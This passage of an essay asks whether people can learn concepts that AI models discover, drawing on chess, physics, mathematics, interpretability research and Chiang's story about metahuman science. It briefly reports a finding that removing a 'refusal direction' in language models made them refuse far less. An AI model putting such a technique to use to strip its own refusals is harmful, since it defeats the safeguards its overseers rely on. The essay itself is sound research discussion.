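Schwartz thinks that particle physics has already reached this point. Physicists identify top quarks, which are heavy and unstable, from the particles they decay into. They traditionally look for known signs, such as a particle called the W boson. Networks trained on simulated collisions do significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements from a network, but Schwartz writes that the network always does better than those measurements alone, and he expects the gap to grow. He gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much of the network's advantage people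 can already explain.

Other findings suggest that some machine concepts are compact. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others, who found a direction in language models linked to refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. They also cite Engels and others, who found that models represent the days of the week on a circle and use it for arithmetic. Each day is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51°, so one rule for adding turns replaces a list of 49 answers. For example, if Sunday is at 0°, Friday is at about 257°. Adding four days, or about 206°, gives 463°. Subtracting a full circle leaves 103°, which is Tuesday.

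These examples are encouraging, but people already had the concepts of refusal and weekdays. Concepts unfamiliar to people may not be as compact.

The way a network stores a concept doesn't show whether people could learn it. *J-Space* notes that a concept is usually spread over many of a network's internal numbers, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* adds that a model can hold far too many concepts for people to map. Each concept may still be simple, just as a tune that fills millions of bytes on a computer may be easy to hum.

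A short explanation can also look more complete than it is. Pierucci and colleagues report experiments by Menon and others in which parts of a network's activity matched a readable concept but had little effect on what the network did. Bushnaq conjectures in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that 5% of the circuits in a large language model might be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. If so, researchers' explanation of that 5% could predict the model's behavior well on ordinary text while missing most of what makes the model superhuman.

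Even a short result may teach people little. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a polynomial formula can be undone near every point, another polynomial formula undoes it everywhere. In July 2026 an AI system disproved it with a counterexample a few lines long. *Mathematics and AI*, a page from the University of Oxford, says anyone can check the counterexample but criticizes such solutions for adding no understanding. People can see that the conjecture is false without learning why it fails or where else to look.

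People do learn some concepts that aren't compact. Most of us recognise a friend's face or a regional accent without being able to list the cues. With enough examples and feedback, people might gain an intuition for a machine concept that they can't explain. That intuition could help a chess player who is short of time, but not an auditor, who needs to understand the concept.

### A new leader every seven weeks

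Mathematicians took nearly three centuries to accept imaginary numbers, and physicists took 25 years to get from Max Planck's first idea of energy quanta to Heisenberg's theory. AI models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the lead on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

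Carter points out that earlier scientific revolutions took generations, and that AI systems could shorten this to years or months. Mathematicians may already be seeing this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes ten days in the summer of 2026 when people announced that two conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, were false, and OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that people could follow all of a superintelligent system's explanations only if they had infinite time.

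But most of the historical delay came from working out the concepts, which later learners didn't have to do. Concepts also keep their value when a new model takes the lead. Schut first reported on the grandmasters' lessons in 2023, about six years after AlphaZero appeared, and the ideas were still worth learning. Someone who wants to learn about chess or proteins can therefore study an old model for as long as she likes. The objection is much stronger for an auditor, who has to understand the model that people are using now.

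Speed could also damage how people learn. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) quotes Terence Tao on why pure mathematicians pose problems. In Tao's view, they have learned that trying to solve a problem, and then digesting any solution, leads to new ideas. They seldom need the answer badly. An AI system that solves the problem too early can cut this process short. For example, if a machine had simply told Bombelli that x = 4 solved his cubic equation, he would have had no reason to calculate with √−121.

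Baker himself uses AI to understand mathematical ideas better, so AI's effect depends on whether people ask for answers or explanations. Gowers imagines models that explain every new proof in as much detail as a reader wants, though he suspects they would also write better textbooks than people could.

### Help that earlier learners did not have

Someone learning from a model has some advantages over Bombelli. He had a few cubic equations that worked out neatly, whereas a model can generate thousands of examples, including pairs that differ in a single detail. The conversational tutor that Kim and colleagues propose could also summarize each session so that learners could compare what they had learned. The examples and summaries would help most with concepts made of many cues, which people can learn only through practice.

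Researchers can also search a model for its most teachable concepts. If people can learn only one in a thousand, a model with a million concepts still has a thousand they could learn. This is a strong reply to the pessimist if the aim is to gain some new knowledge. It doesn't help researchers check a model for hidden faults, because a dangerous concept may be one that people can't learn.

Machines and people may also end up with similar concepts because they are learning about the same world. Pierucci and colleagues describe Huh and others' *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that increasingly capable models come to represent reality in a shared way, even if they trained on different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence for this after correcting for the size of the models. Models still tended to represent the same things as most similar to each other, but the overall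 structure of their representations matched less.

If different models learned the same concept, that would suggest the concept reflects something real and isn't an accident of training. But as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could share a distinction that no person can describe. Language models could also resemble us because they learn mostly from human writing. AlphaZero learned without human games, so the familiar chess concepts in its network can't have come from them. Those concepts are therefore better evidence that the structure of a task can lead people and machines to the same ideas.

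### Crumbs from the table

*Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000), a short story in *Nature*, imagines humans who can no longer keep up with science. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, describe it as an editorial for a science journal of the distant future. Genetically altered "metahumans" have taken over research and share their findings directly from brain to brain by *digital neural transfer*. Translations into human language puzzle even the most brilliant readers. No human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Human scientists instead interpret the metahumans' papers, take apart their devices and observe their laboratories from a distance.

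The story is a good test of the argument from precedent, because its humans have all the advantages that people had in the history of science. They know quantum mechanics, have journals and colleagues, and are willing to work hard. They still fall behind because the fourth premise fails. The new ideas did not begin in minds like theirs, and the ideas depend on a way of communicating that an unaltered brain can't use.

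Even so, one group deciphers ten-year-old genetics papers, and experiments confirm its reading. Others gain new insights from the devices. People in the story can learn some superhuman concepts, but too slowly and selectively to reach the frontier. This is a more plausible outcome for people learning from AI than understanding nothing. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) calls the story's picture of science "oddly familiar", and most people who learned quantum mechanics were interpreting someone else's work.

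People studying an AI model can record everything that happens inside it and change it, while the scientists in Chiang's story can only watch from outside. Those scientists also study a metahuman particle collider with a detector that the metahumans made, and they don't understand how the detector works. A researcher who asks one AI model to explain another may be in much the same position unless she can check the explanation herself.

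The editorial ends with a reminder that humans invented the technologies that made metahumans possible, and that they "were no smarter than we". This is a precedent for people creating something that surpasses them, but not evidence that they can understand what it discovers.
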